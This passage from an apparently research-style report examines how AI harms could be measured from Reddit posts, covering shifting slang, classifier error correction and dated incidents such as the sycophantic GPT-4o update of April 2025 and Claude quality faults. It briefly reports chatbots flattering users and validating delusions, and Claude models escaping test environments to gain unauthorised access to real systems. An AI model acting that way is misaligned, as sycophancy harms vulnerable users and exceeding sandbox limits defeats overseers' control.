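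Software developers then gave "AI psychosis" another meaning. In March 2026, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy described being in a "state of AI psychosis" since December (Axios, *AI agents are scrambling power users' brains*, 2026). He meant that he was spending 16 hours a day directing coding agents to find out what they could do. Fortune (2026) traces this to a change in his working habits in December, when agents began to write most of his code. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, called a similar experience "cyber psychosis".

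Both meanings are now in use. Oblomovka's blog post *AI Psychosis, AI Apotheosis* points out that a term can change at different speeds in different communities, until people no longer understand one another. A monitor covering both mental health forums and programming forums would therefore collect posts that use the same phrase for a medical emergency and for a very long working day.

"Slop" has spread in a similar way. Oxford University Press's *Oxford Word of the Year 2026* (2026) defines it as low-quality material produced by AI. Programmers also use it for bad code. *Agent Psychosis*, a developer's blog post from January 2026, calls a web browser written by AI agents "pure slop". Oxford's word of the year is "slopaganda", meaning AI-made propaganda. The word dates from the 1920s, when it had nothing to do with computers, and its relative frequency recently rose by 1,300% in a year.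 That rise doesn't measure how much AI propaganda increased, because people also wrote about it before they had a single word for it.

"Clanker" is an insult for droids in *Star Wars*, and in 2025 people began using it for real robots and chatbots. It usually expresses contempt, often as a joke, and many posts that contain it describe no harm.

### How four tools handle a new word

A word list drawn up in 2025 would not include OpenClaw, an agent program that many people were discussing by early 2026, so it would miss complaints that named only that product. Adding words can also bring in irrelevant posts, since "Gemini" is both a chatbot and a star sign. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) found 5,895 tweets from September 2022 that contained "smack", a slang term for heroin. Only 28 were about opioids, so more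 than 99% of the matches were irrelevant, but a list without the word would have missed those 28.

A trained sentiment model gives each word or phrase a weight learned from old examples. If "psychosis" appeared in those examples mainly in accounts of illness, the model will probably score an excited developer's post that uses the word as very negative. The average score can then fall because developers have started using the word, even though nobody feels worse. Retraining helps, as it did with the vaccine tweets, but someone has to label new examples first.

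If researchers fit a topic model once and keep it, a typical word-based version ignores words that were not in the original texts and assigns new posts to whichever old topic fits best. If they refit it, the topics change. A 2025 topic about delusions might split in two in 2026, or absorb posts about overwork, leaving no continuous series to plot. Carpenter and colleagues also note that it isn't always clear which topics match the subject a researcher wants to follow.

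A large language model handles new slang best because it can use the rest of the post. To simulate new slang, Carpenter and colleagues took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 about other things, and replaced each ambiguous term with the name of a Pokémon. The share of opioid tweets that a word list from the US Drug Enforcement Administration caught fell from 95% to 10%. Four language models still caught 58.7% on average, and 98.1% of the tweets they flagged were about opioids.

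That result is good for finding new harms, because a reader who sees a few of the flagged tweets can learn the new word and search for the rest. It is less reassuring for measuring a trend, because the models had recognised nearly all of the same tweets before the change. If a whole community switched to a new word, the count could fall by about two fifths without any change in drug use. However, real slang spreads gradually, and a Pokémon's name may mislead the models more than most new words would.

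Rowe and colleagues face this problem in reverse, because they refined their instructions on recent posts and then applied them to posts going back to January 2025. If the instructions suit the language of 2026 better than that of 2025, the filter will miss more of the older posts, and harm will seem to rise. The effect may be small, since the model dates from August 2026 and its training data probably includes the vocabulary of both years. The check of 100 posts covers all 18 months together, so it can't show whether the effect exists.

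### When the annotating model changes

Prompting a language model avoids GFT's problem with chance matches such as "oscar nominations". Rowe and colleagues' filter checked each post against a written description and was not fitted to a past series, so a topic could not be included just because it was popular at the right time of year.

But the filter depends on a company's model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that such models may change without notice. Companies also withdraw models. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes an attempt to re-query all 15 models named in a study. By mid-July 2026, the provider had withdrawn ten of them, including four that the researchers had tested only a month earlier.

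A model update can change results suddenly. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) followed GPT models for 18 months on a fixed task, predicting an electrical property of materials, and found that one change by OpenAI in November 2024 shifted the typical error substantially within a day. An update can also change individual labels without changing overall accuracy. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) compared how Google's Gemini classified 12 mathematics exercises before and after an update. The number of correct answers stayed the same, but three right answers had become wrong and three wrong ones right. Twelve exercises are too few to estimate how often labels change this way.

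More detailed instructions don't necessarily protect against this. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared successive versions of models that judged search results. In nearly every model family, more correct judgments became wrong from one version to the next with a step-by-step rubric than with a simple prompt. The researchers suspect that a change at any one step can alter the final answer.

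Switching to a new model distorts the count if it flags more or fewer posts than the old one. Of the "smack" tweets, GPT-5 flagged 30 as being about opioids, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 72. A human reader had labelled 28 as opioid-related. GPT-5 found 25 of these and Gemini found 27, but Gemini also flagged many that the reader had marked as unrelated or unclear. A monitor that switched from GPT-5 to Gemini would have reported 2.4 times as many opioid tweets from identical data.

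Keeping the old model forever is only a partial solution, because it will fall behind changes in the language. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) explains that the maker of an open-weight model can't change or withdraw a copy that researchers store and run themselves. When a monitor switches models, its operators can run both on the same posts for a few months and measure the difference in their counts. Better still, they can reclassify the whole archive with the new model. At the prices Rowe and colleagues paid, filtering all 5.7 million posts again would cost about $2,600. The operators would need to have kept the original texts, because a new collection would lack posts that users have deleted.

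### How often the choice of model changes the conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how much such choices affect research findings. They used 18 language models and several prompts to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with these labels, such as whether one party's manifestos take more right-wing positions on the economy than another's, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

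Baumann and colleagues found that the best language models they tested led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for half. Most errors were failures to find a real difference. The risk of a wrong conclusion was highest when a result was close to the threshold of statistical significance. It also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying political ideology. They found no pattern of lower risk on tasks where human readers agree with each other.

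Prompt wording explained less than 1% of the variation in risk. Yet a dishonest researcher could have produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed by choosing among the models and prompts tested. These findings are compatible because one reasonable prompt fixed in advance is usually about as good as another, but someone who tries many and reports only one can get almost any result.

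Rowe and colleagues revised their prompt to match hand labels, not to produce a particular trend. But comparing one month with another is the same kind of test as those in the experiment. Nobody has yet checked whether the rise in AI harm posts would look the same with a different model, though Rowe and colleagues list that comparison as future work.

### Correcting a count for the classifier's errors

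The share of posts that a classifier flags depends on how many posts are truly about AI harm, how many of those it detects, and how many of the others it flags by mistake.

flagged share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

The first term is the posts it flags correctly and the second is the false alarms. Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

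Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. It requires recall and specificity for the full collection, not for a sample in which half the posts were flagged, like the one Rowe and colleagues checked. Their reported precision of 0.70 and recall of 0.97 imply the sample counts in the table below. The lower rows scale those counts up to the 5,754,505 posts the filter processed.

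| | AI harm, by hand check | No AI harm, by hand check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample, flagged | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Sample, not flagged | 1 | 49 | 50 |
| Full collection, flagged | 402,000 | 172,000 | 575,000 |
| Full collection, not flagged | 104,000 | 5,076,000 | 5,180,000 |

Rowe and colleagues don't publish the scaled-up figures, but simple arithmetic on their results gives them. The one missed post in the sample represents about 104,000 missed posts in the full collection, so recall is 402,000 out of 506,000, or about 0.80. Specificity is about 0.967. The filter flagged 575,000 posts, more than the estimated 506,000 true AI harm posts, because it produced more false alarms than misses.

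The recall estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single missed post among 50. If the reviewers had found no missed posts, the estimate would be 1, and if they had found two, it would be 0.66. A standard 95% interval for one miss in 50 runs from about 0.05% to 10.6%, which puts recall between 0.42 and 0.99 even if the precision of 0.70 is exactly right.

The count is also sensitive to small changes in specificity, because so many posts are not about AI harm. If specificity fell by one percentage point, the filter would flag about 52,000 more posts, an increase of 9%. The number of true AI harm posts would have to rise by about 14% to have the same effect.

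The table below shows how a drop in the classifier's specificity could mislead a monitor. In both months, 8.7% of the posts are truly about AI harm and recall is 0.80, but specificity falls from 0.967 in the first month to 0.957 in the second.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | 10.0% | 10.9% |
| True share, if researchers reuse month 1's specificity | 8.7% | 9.9% |
| True share, if they measure specificity again | 8.7% | 8.7% |

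With the old specificity, the correction makes the false rise bigger. The raw share goes up by 9%, and the "corrected" one by 14%.

Falling specificity probably did not produce the whole rise of roughly 50% in Rowe and colleagues' monthly count, though it could have produced part of it. If the forums produced about the same number of posts each month, specificity would have had to fall by nearly five points to explain the whole rise, which is a lot for one fixed model in so short a time. In *Hatevolution*, GPT-4o's specificity fell by about six points, but over five years of Reddit posts and on a task where it made far more errors.

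False positives distort small categories more. If the model wrongly assigned one in 100 of the other AI harm posts to the subcategory for severe mental health crises and self-harm, the subcategory would gain about 5,700 posts and more than double in size. The correction formula helps little with such a rare category, because slightly overestimating the false-alarm rate can make the estimated true share negative.

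### Fresh labels every month

The remedy is for people to label a new random sample of posts in every period. Mueller and Salathé proposed continuous labelling in *Crowdbreaks* (2018), two years before their drift experiment and partly in response to GFT's failure. Volunteers and paid workers would label new tweets as they arrived, and the system would retrain its classifier on the labels.

*Crowdbreaks* gave priority to recent tweets and to those with the least certain classifications. This improves a classifier efficiently but makes a poor sample for measuring its performance, because difficult tweets are not typical. A monitor needs a separate sample, drawn at random from both the flagged and the unflagged posts.

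Researchers need to label many unflagged posts, because even a low rate of misses among so many posts can add up to a lot of missed harm posts. If they labelled 200 flagged and 800 unflagged posts a month at the volumes in the Google study, they could estimate the number of true AI harm posts to within about 12% and detect a change of roughly 17% or more from one month to the next. With only 50 flagged and 50 unflagged posts, the margin of error for a single month would be about 40%. At a minute per post, labelling 1,000 posts takes one reader about 17 hours.

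With such a sample, researchers can correct the count without assuming that recall or specificity has stayed the same. They start with the flagged share and add the average difference between the human labels and the model's, weighted to represent the full collection. In the Google data, the flagged share is 10.0%. Removing the false alarms subtracts 3.0 points and including the misses adds 1.8, which gives 8.8%. This correction is the basic idea of design-based supervised learning, one of the methods that Baumann and colleagues tested. Another, confidence-driven inference, also uses the model's stated confidence to decide which texts people should label.

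Both methods reduced false positives to the expected rate, but they increased the share of real effects that went undetected by up to 60 percentage points. The correction replaces the model's bias with the random error of a small human sample. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. A monitor that reports a rise in some harm should therefore check whether the rise also appears in the hand-labelled posts alone. A real but modest rise may not show up there, so failing to find one is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

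Human readers also have to keep up with the language. In the opioid study, a reader marked a tweet about "actavis" as irrelevant, while all four language models flagged it. The researchers looked the word up and concluded that the models were probably right, because Actavis once made a codeine cough syrup that people mix into a drink called lean. The two reviewers in the Google study agreed on 90% of the filter's decisions before discussing them. If different people label posts in later years, they should also relabel some of the old ones, so that differences between readers aren't mistaken for a change in harm.

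## AI failures with a known date: what Reddit posts showed and when

Company records show when some AI failures began. For these failures, researchers can ask whether users complained before the company and the press noticed, and whether complaints grew with the fault or with news coverage of it. However, the dates of the faults are much better established than the dates of the posts.

### Grief over withdrawn chatbots

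About 8,500 of the posts that Rowe and colleagues collected, or 1.5%, are about grief over an AI companion that a company discontinued or changed. More than half come from r/CharacterAI, r/ChatGPTcomplaints and r/ChatGPT. The weekly count peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users protested, and the count peaked again when the company retired it permanently in February 2026. Smaller peaks came after Character.AI, a companion service, restricted users under 18 in October 2025 and phased out its older chat models in April and May 2026.

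This quick reaction to a public event is different from discovering a hidden harm, because OpenAI knew when it was withdrawing its model. The company could still learn from the posts how much people minded.

Dates can't separate harm from the attention effect in this case. A withdrawal both hurts users and makes news, so posts by people who lost a companion and posts by people who read about it appear in the same week. The heights of the two peaks are also hard to compare. Rowe and colleagues chose forums by their content in May and June 2026, and a forum for complaints about ChatGPT may have been much busier in February than in the previous August.

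### The flattering update of April 2025

An unannounced fault is a better test. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and completed the rollout the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company expected a fairly subtle change and did not proactively announce it, so the early complaints were probably not prompted by an announcement.

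OpenAI's own tests of the update had mostly looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI trusted the positive test results.

OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the model on, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. A monitor that relies on complaints could miss this kind of fault, because people who enjoy being agreed with have no reason to complain.

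The company watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the rollback followed widespread reports of excessive flattery. On April 30 the programmer Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called the fault a big story and said he had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it. Users seem to have noticed first, and some journalists were still preparing stories after the fix was in place.

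This is encouraging, but it isn't yet evidence that a Reddit monitor would work. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the feedback came from Reddit, or how much it relied on complaints rather than its own usage data. No one seems to have published a daily count of Reddit posts for that weekend, so the first post, the peak and the effect of press coverage are unknown.

Rowe and colleagues could probably produce such a count, since their collection starts in January 2025 and their model extracted "sycophancy and excessive agreement" as one of its concepts. But none of their 47 subcategories is named for sycophancy, so posts about it were probably scattered over several, and no single subcategory would show the full jump.

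A monitor would also have needed to be very fast to help, because OpenAI recognised the problem on the Sunday, only three days after the rollout began. Counting each post seven days after it appears, which corrects for deleted posts, would have given a first figure on May 1, two days after the rollback ended. A monitor therefore needs a provisional daily count for alarms as well as a delayed count for trends.

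### The thread about delusions

That spring, a thread on r/ChatGPT titled "Chatgpt induced psychosis" drew public attention to a more serious harm. The poster, a 27-year-old teacher, described a partner who was convinced that ChatGPT had given him the answers to the universe. Other users replied with similar stories about people close to them. Miles Klee then interviewed the teacher for a Rolling Stone feature and wrote that the thread had attracted a lot of attention online that week.

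FlowingData (2025) quoted the Rolling Stone feature on May 7, so the Reddit thread had spread by then. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions*, published in Futurism, relayed both the feature and the Reddit accounts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents built from news reports. Its entry, *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns* (2025), is dated May 20 and cites the Reddit testimonies and the Rolling Stone feature, so it can't independently confirm either.

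Reddit posts about these cases appeared before the press coverage, but the harm had started earlier. The teacher told Rolling Stone that her partner became captivated by ChatGPT in four or five weeks. If so, this case began by about April 9, two weeks before OpenAI's update made ChatGPT more flattering, so the update can't have started it, though it may have made such cases worse. The update may also have helped the thread spread, since people were already discussing how agreeable ChatGPT had become.

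A popular thread can make old cases look like an outbreak. Suppose that from January on, ten families a month have an experience like this and none of them posts about it. In early May they learn from a thread that others have had the same experience, and half of the 40 families affected so far write about theirs. The number of posts rises from zero to 20 in a week, while new cases continue at ten a month. One woman in the Rolling Stone feature was horrified and relieved to learn from the thread that she was not alone.

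Rowe and colleagues left out comments, so they would have missed most of this burst. Their method would count the thread as one post, however many people told their stories in the replies, but it would count every thread that people started after reading the press coverage. A chart of posts could therefore show the rise coming after the news, even though the discussion on Reddit came before it.

Nobody seems to have measured how many posts the coverage produced. Finding out whether delusions themselves became more common would require clinical and survey data.

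### Complaints that looked like grumbling

Faults in Anthropic's chatbot Claude in the summer of 2025 took much longer to become known. Anthropic's public log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one fault from August 5 to September 4. It affected a small percentage of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, and its effect grew from August 29. Another fault affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and a smaller model from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic opened an incident in the first week of September and described both faults on September 9, five weeks after the earlier one began.

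Users reported worse answers in August, but at first this looked like normal variation in performance, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). A fault that affects only some users can be hard to detect from complaint counts. Suppose a forum gets 100 complaints a week that a model has become worse, even when nothing is wrong with it. If a fault makes 1% of users ten times as likely to complain, the weekly total rises to 109, which is within the ordinary variation of about ten either way. If the fault spreads to 10% of users, the total rises to 190, well above that range. Something similar may have happened when the effect of the Claude fault grew at the end of August.

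Users also had theories about the cause. As Willison (2025) notes in *Anthropic status*, Anthropic responded to accusations in its log, denying that it ever lowers quality on purpose to cope with demand. OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 that month may have added to the complaints by giving users something new to compare Claude with. Anthropic's own tests did not help separate real faults from grumbling. In the postmortem Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, the company explains that its evaluations missed what users were reporting and that its privacy limits slowed the inquiry.

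The log includes thanks to users for "detailed community reports" that helped engineers find and isolate the faults. The number of complaints had been ambiguous for weeks, but precise descriptions of what went wrong gave engineers something to investigate.

Much the same happened in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

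- From March 4 to April 7, the agent by default spent less effort on each task, to reduce delays.
- From March 26 to April 10, a bug kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.
- From April 16 to April 20, a new instruction limited how much the agent could write between steps, which made its code worse.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users described very different symptoms, depending on when they used the agent and for what. A single bug made the agent forgetful and, Anthropic believes, used up people's allowances faster than expected. A classifier might file those complaints under errors and billing, and neither category would show the whole problem. But combining all the complaints makes three separate changes look like one long decline.

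Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first reproduce the problems. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug harder to find, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm its cause. The April instruction had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a drop of 3%. The company again credited users who had sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples online.

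In both years, users correctly reported problems that the company's tests missed, so their posts are worth reading. A count of Reddit posts might still have missed the 2025 faults if r/ClaudeAI's moderators were already sending performance complaints to a single thread by August.

### September 2026: a surge of attention

The closest AI equivalent to the flu coverage of 2012–13 began when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) dates the post to the evening of September 8, 2026, Pacific time. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, dates it to September 9 and reports that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days.

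The post had over 115 million views on September 9, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It had 159 million the next day, when Newton wrote about it in *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026), and 169 million by September 13. About two thirds of the 169 million views therefore came within roughly a day.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. The warnings were similar, so audience size is weak evidence of how much the danger had grown. Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres had already made the public receptive, and that an "availability cascade" may have followed, in which a claim, true or false, comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing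 it.

The alarm had a real basis, just as there was real flu in early 2013. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic, after a disclosure by OpenAI, searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The incidents came to light through logs, and a Reddit monitor would have missed all four because no ordinary user was there to post about them.

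No public count seems to cover September, so it is unclear whether Reddit posts about AI fears rose that month and whether first-person reports of harm rose with them. Rowe and colleagues' data end on June 30. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026), a study of the forum r/teenagers, stops in July, but it shows that any September jump would have come on top of an earlier rise. Posts matching a list of AI keywords made up 0.43% of the forum in 2023–2025 and 1.08% in the first seven months of 2026. The number of matching posts rose less sharply, from about 260 a month to 430, because the forum's total monthly posts fell by a third.

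The surge could easily have distorted a count of AI harm posts that includes expressions of dread. Rowe and colleagues' category for anxiety about AI and the future averages about 2,300 posts a month. If one in 100,000 views of Coxon's post had led someone to write such a post in the monitored forums, the category would have gained 1,690 posts, an increase of about three quarters. The total for all AI harms, about 41,000 posts a month earlier in the year, would have risen by only 4%.

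Part of such a rise would be real distress. Coleman (2026), in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, reported in October that therapists were seeing more clients anxious about AI, but gave no counts. A record of harms can also grow without any harm. OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) logs Coxon's resignation as an AI hazard, while noting that no harm had occurred.

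The surge offers a way to measure the attention effect, because a resignation doesn't immediately make coding agents delete more files. If first-person reports of deleted files doubled in the week after September 8, it was probably because people had become more willing to post about them. Researchers could compare several weeks on each side of that date, separating concrete losses from fears about the future. Because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at around the same time, they would do best to start with reports about other companies' products.

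### Remembered successes and uncounted false alarms

| Event | Onset | First posts | Peak | Press effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o withdrawn | August 2025 and February 2026 | Within days | In the same months | Inseparable from the harm |
| GPT-4o made too flattering | April 24–25, 2025 | User feedback by April 27; Reddit date unknown | Unknown | Unknown; a big story by April 30 |
| Delusions linked to ChatGPT | No single date; one case by about April 9, 2025 | Well-known thread by early May | Unknown | Unknown; feature by May 7 |
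| Claude faults | August 5, 2025, worse from August 29 | Complaints in August; Reddit date unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Extinction warning | September 8, 2026; no new harm | Unknown | Unknown | 169 million views on X in five days; effect on Reddit unknown |

The table can't show how often Reddit posts raise false alarms, even if every gap were filled and Reddit turned out to have been early each time. People remember these failures because a company confirmed them or the press covered them. When users post angrily for a week about a model that is working normally, no one publishes a postmortem. GFT's early alarms in 2011 and 2012 also looked better before anyone checked them against the official flu count.

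A monitor can raise many false alarms. Suppose it checks all 47 of Rowe and colleagues' subcategories every week and raises an alarm whenever a count is so high that chance alone would produce it only once in 40 weeks. In a year it would make 2,444 checks and raise about 61 false alarms. If five real faults occurred and it caught them all, only five of its roughly 66 alarms would be right. News coverage and changes to Reddit would add false alarms. A stricter threshold would remove some, but it would also make the monitor slower to catch real faults that affect few users, or make it miss them.

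In a forward test, researchers would have to record every alarm, true or false, along with when the monitor raised it, which posts were available then, and the dates of the first news story and the company's first notice. They should also decide beforehand what will count as confirmation and how long to wait for it. Otherwise they could match almost any alarm to some later event, because AI companies change their products so often.

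Misses are harder to record, because the researchers need to know about faults that set off no alarm. Status pages and postmortems list only the faults that a company has found and disclosed. A company could give the researchers a dated list of all its updates at the end of the year, including the harmless ones. The harmless updates would serve as controls, like the six unlisted side effects in the trial by Pierce and colleagues. They would show how often complaints jump just because users notice a change.

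Like GFT, the monitor also needs to be compared with a simpler method. Someone who reads the technology news and the companies' status pages every morning costs little and would have caught several of the events in the table. The test should record how many real faults the monitor found before that person did, and how many hours its operators spent on false alarms.

One year may not be enough to measure the monitor's detection rate. If five faults occur in that time and the monitor catches them all, the true rate could still be as low as 48%, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval.

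## Independent records of AI harm that could check a Reddit count

Critics could measure GFT's errors against ILINet because ILINet rarely changed its case definition, had a known denominator (all visits to its clinics), depended little on news coverage, and published data weekly. No existing record of AI harm has all four properties.

| Record | Fixed definition | Known denominator | Independent of news | Regular publication |
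|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILINet, for comparison | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Weekly |
| Reports to a support group | Partly | No | No | No |
| Patients' medical records | Differs between studies | Yes | Partly | No |
| OpenAI's estimates | The company can change it | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Incident databases | Partly | No | No | Continuous |
| Reports required by law | Yes | No | Mostly | Yearly in California from 2027 |
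| Opinion polls | If the question stays the same | Yes | No, since opinions follow news | Irregular |

### Accounts collected by a support group

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that people submitted through the website of the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. In 95 accounts, people described harm to themselves, and in the other 90, a relative, partner or friend described the harm. Pairs of clinically experienced raters judged that 102 accounts described delusions. In 50 of those, the chatbot had validated the belief.

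The true share of chatbot delusions that involve validation may not be half. Suppose it is 25%, but people whose chatbot agreed with them are three times as likely to find and fill in the form, because they have a clearer reason to blame the chatbot. Half of the accounts would then describe validation. The error could also go the other way, since an account may leave out validation that occurred. The count of 185 can't give a rate either, because nobody knows how many people suffered such harm and never saw the form. Morrin and colleagues acknowledge this and call their findings preliminary signal detection.

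The dates are similarly hard to interpret. Only 86 accounts gave the month the harm began, and most of those fell between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues mention growing use of chatbots, the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 and a new memory feature as possible reasons. But the survey's timing could have produced much of the pattern. It opened in August 2025, so anyone harmed in 2023 had to remember it for two years, and people harmed in the last weeks before it closed had little time to report. Press coverage of chatbot delusions had also begun in May 2025.

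The accounts do help with the design of a Reddit monitor. Loss of insight, or being unable to recognise that one is ill, was 38 percentage points more common in accounts by relatives and friends than in first-hand ones. A monitor that counts only first-person posts would therefore miss many of these cases. Even clinically experienced raters found the accounts hard to classify. In 71% of cases they agreed on whether delusions were present, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Reddit posts are also brief and unverified, so labellers would probably have similar trouble with them.

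### What doctors write in patients' notes

Hospital records provide a denominator, the number of patients treated. In the largest review so far, researchers in Denmark searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, the search included misspellings such as "ChatGBT" and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. The most common problem was worsened delusions, with 11 cases.

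That is 0.07% of the patients, but it is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how many were harmed, because a case could be found only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and a member of staff thought it worth writing down. Aarhus University's *New research* reports a clear increase over time in notes about possible harm. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who leads the research group, attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. The attention effect applies to doctors too. A psychiatrist who has read about chatbot delusions is more likely to ask about them, so the count goes up even if patients are no worse.

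*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* covers 40 months of records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, up to April 2026. The search found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Three raters judged that 28 had AI psychosis, 17 had used AI without apparent harm, and 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded conversations with an AI. A simple keyword count would have included all 73. About 61% of the patients with AI psychosis were in their first psychotic episode, so many of them would not have appeared in a study limited to people with a long psychiatric history.

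The timing of the AI psychosis cases is weak evidence that GPT-4o contributed to them. Most of the cases came after the model's release in May 2024, and the researchers stress that it was more sycophantic. But more than half of the 40 months studied also came after the release, so most cases would have fallen in that period even at a constant rate. The number of people using chatbots was also growing.

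Staff awareness would matter much less if clinics asked every patient the same questions. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* comes close to this design. It reports chatbot use among consecutive patients who sought psychotherapy at a German university clinic over six months. The study measures use rather than harm, but it included patients because they came to the clinic, not because a doctor had noticed a problem.

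Two other projects could add detail. South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* describes a plan to count mentions of chatbots in anonymised records and review a set of records from people with psychosis. Researchers in California plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment histories, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

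### OpenAI's estimates from its own traffic

An AI company can look for signs of trouble in conversations whether or not the user complains. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Of 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so the three numbers can't be added.

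None of these figures measures harm from the product, and all of them are very sensitive to detection errors, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose 0.02% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system detects all of them but also wrongly flags five in every 10,000 other users. The reported share would be 0.07%, and five out of seven flagged users would be false alarms. If a later version wrongly flagged six in 10,000, the reported share would rise 14%, to 0.08%, even if no one's health had changed.

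OpenAI warned that its later measurements might not be comparable with these because its tools would change. It does not seem to have turned the estimates into a regular series. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If the share with possible psychosis or mania was still 0.07%, growth in users alone would have raised the number of people from 560,000 to 630,000.

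In its 2025 announcement, OpenAI also reported on something closer to harm, the rate at which ChatGPT's replies in such conversations fell short of the company's own standards. It estimated that an update had reduced this rate by 65% for mental health and by about 80% for emotional reliance. A monthly rate, based on a random sample of conversations and unchanged standards, would be a valuable check on complaints about a chatbot's behaviour. Outsiders would still have to trust the company to apply its standards consistently, and the clinicians who scored replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

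### Databases built from news stories

Incident databases seem like the obvious records to check a Reddit count against, because they list individual AI failures and keep growing. Rowe and colleagues describe the two best known. The OECD's monitor uses language models to collect incidents from international news and has more than 17,000. The AI Incident Database has over 1,600 reports, which contributors submit from news, industry and academic sources.

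An incident usually enters such a database because a journalist wrote about it, so journalists' choices affect which harms appear most often. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of media reports, found that suicidal thoughts and behaviour were the most frequent outcomes. Of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied, however, 102 described delusions and only 11 mentioned suicidal thoughts. Neither source gives the true proportions, but a suicide is more likely to make the news than a delusion that ends in a lost job. Collections assembled for other purposes can also misrepresent how common each harm is. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) gathered 18 documented cases to build tests for chatbots. They chose exactly three for each of six conditions,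 including addiction, psychosis and homicide, so their list doesn't show which condition is most common.

OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) classes the Danish study of patients' records as an AI incident, with an AI-generated explanation that chatbot use had "directly led" to worsening illness and even suicides. Aarhus University states that the study does not document a direct causal relationship. The entry's summary includes the number of patients whose records the researchers searched (54,000) but not the number who may have been harmed (38). A count of entries by date would show one new incident in February 2026, although the patients' notes had accumulated over a longer period.

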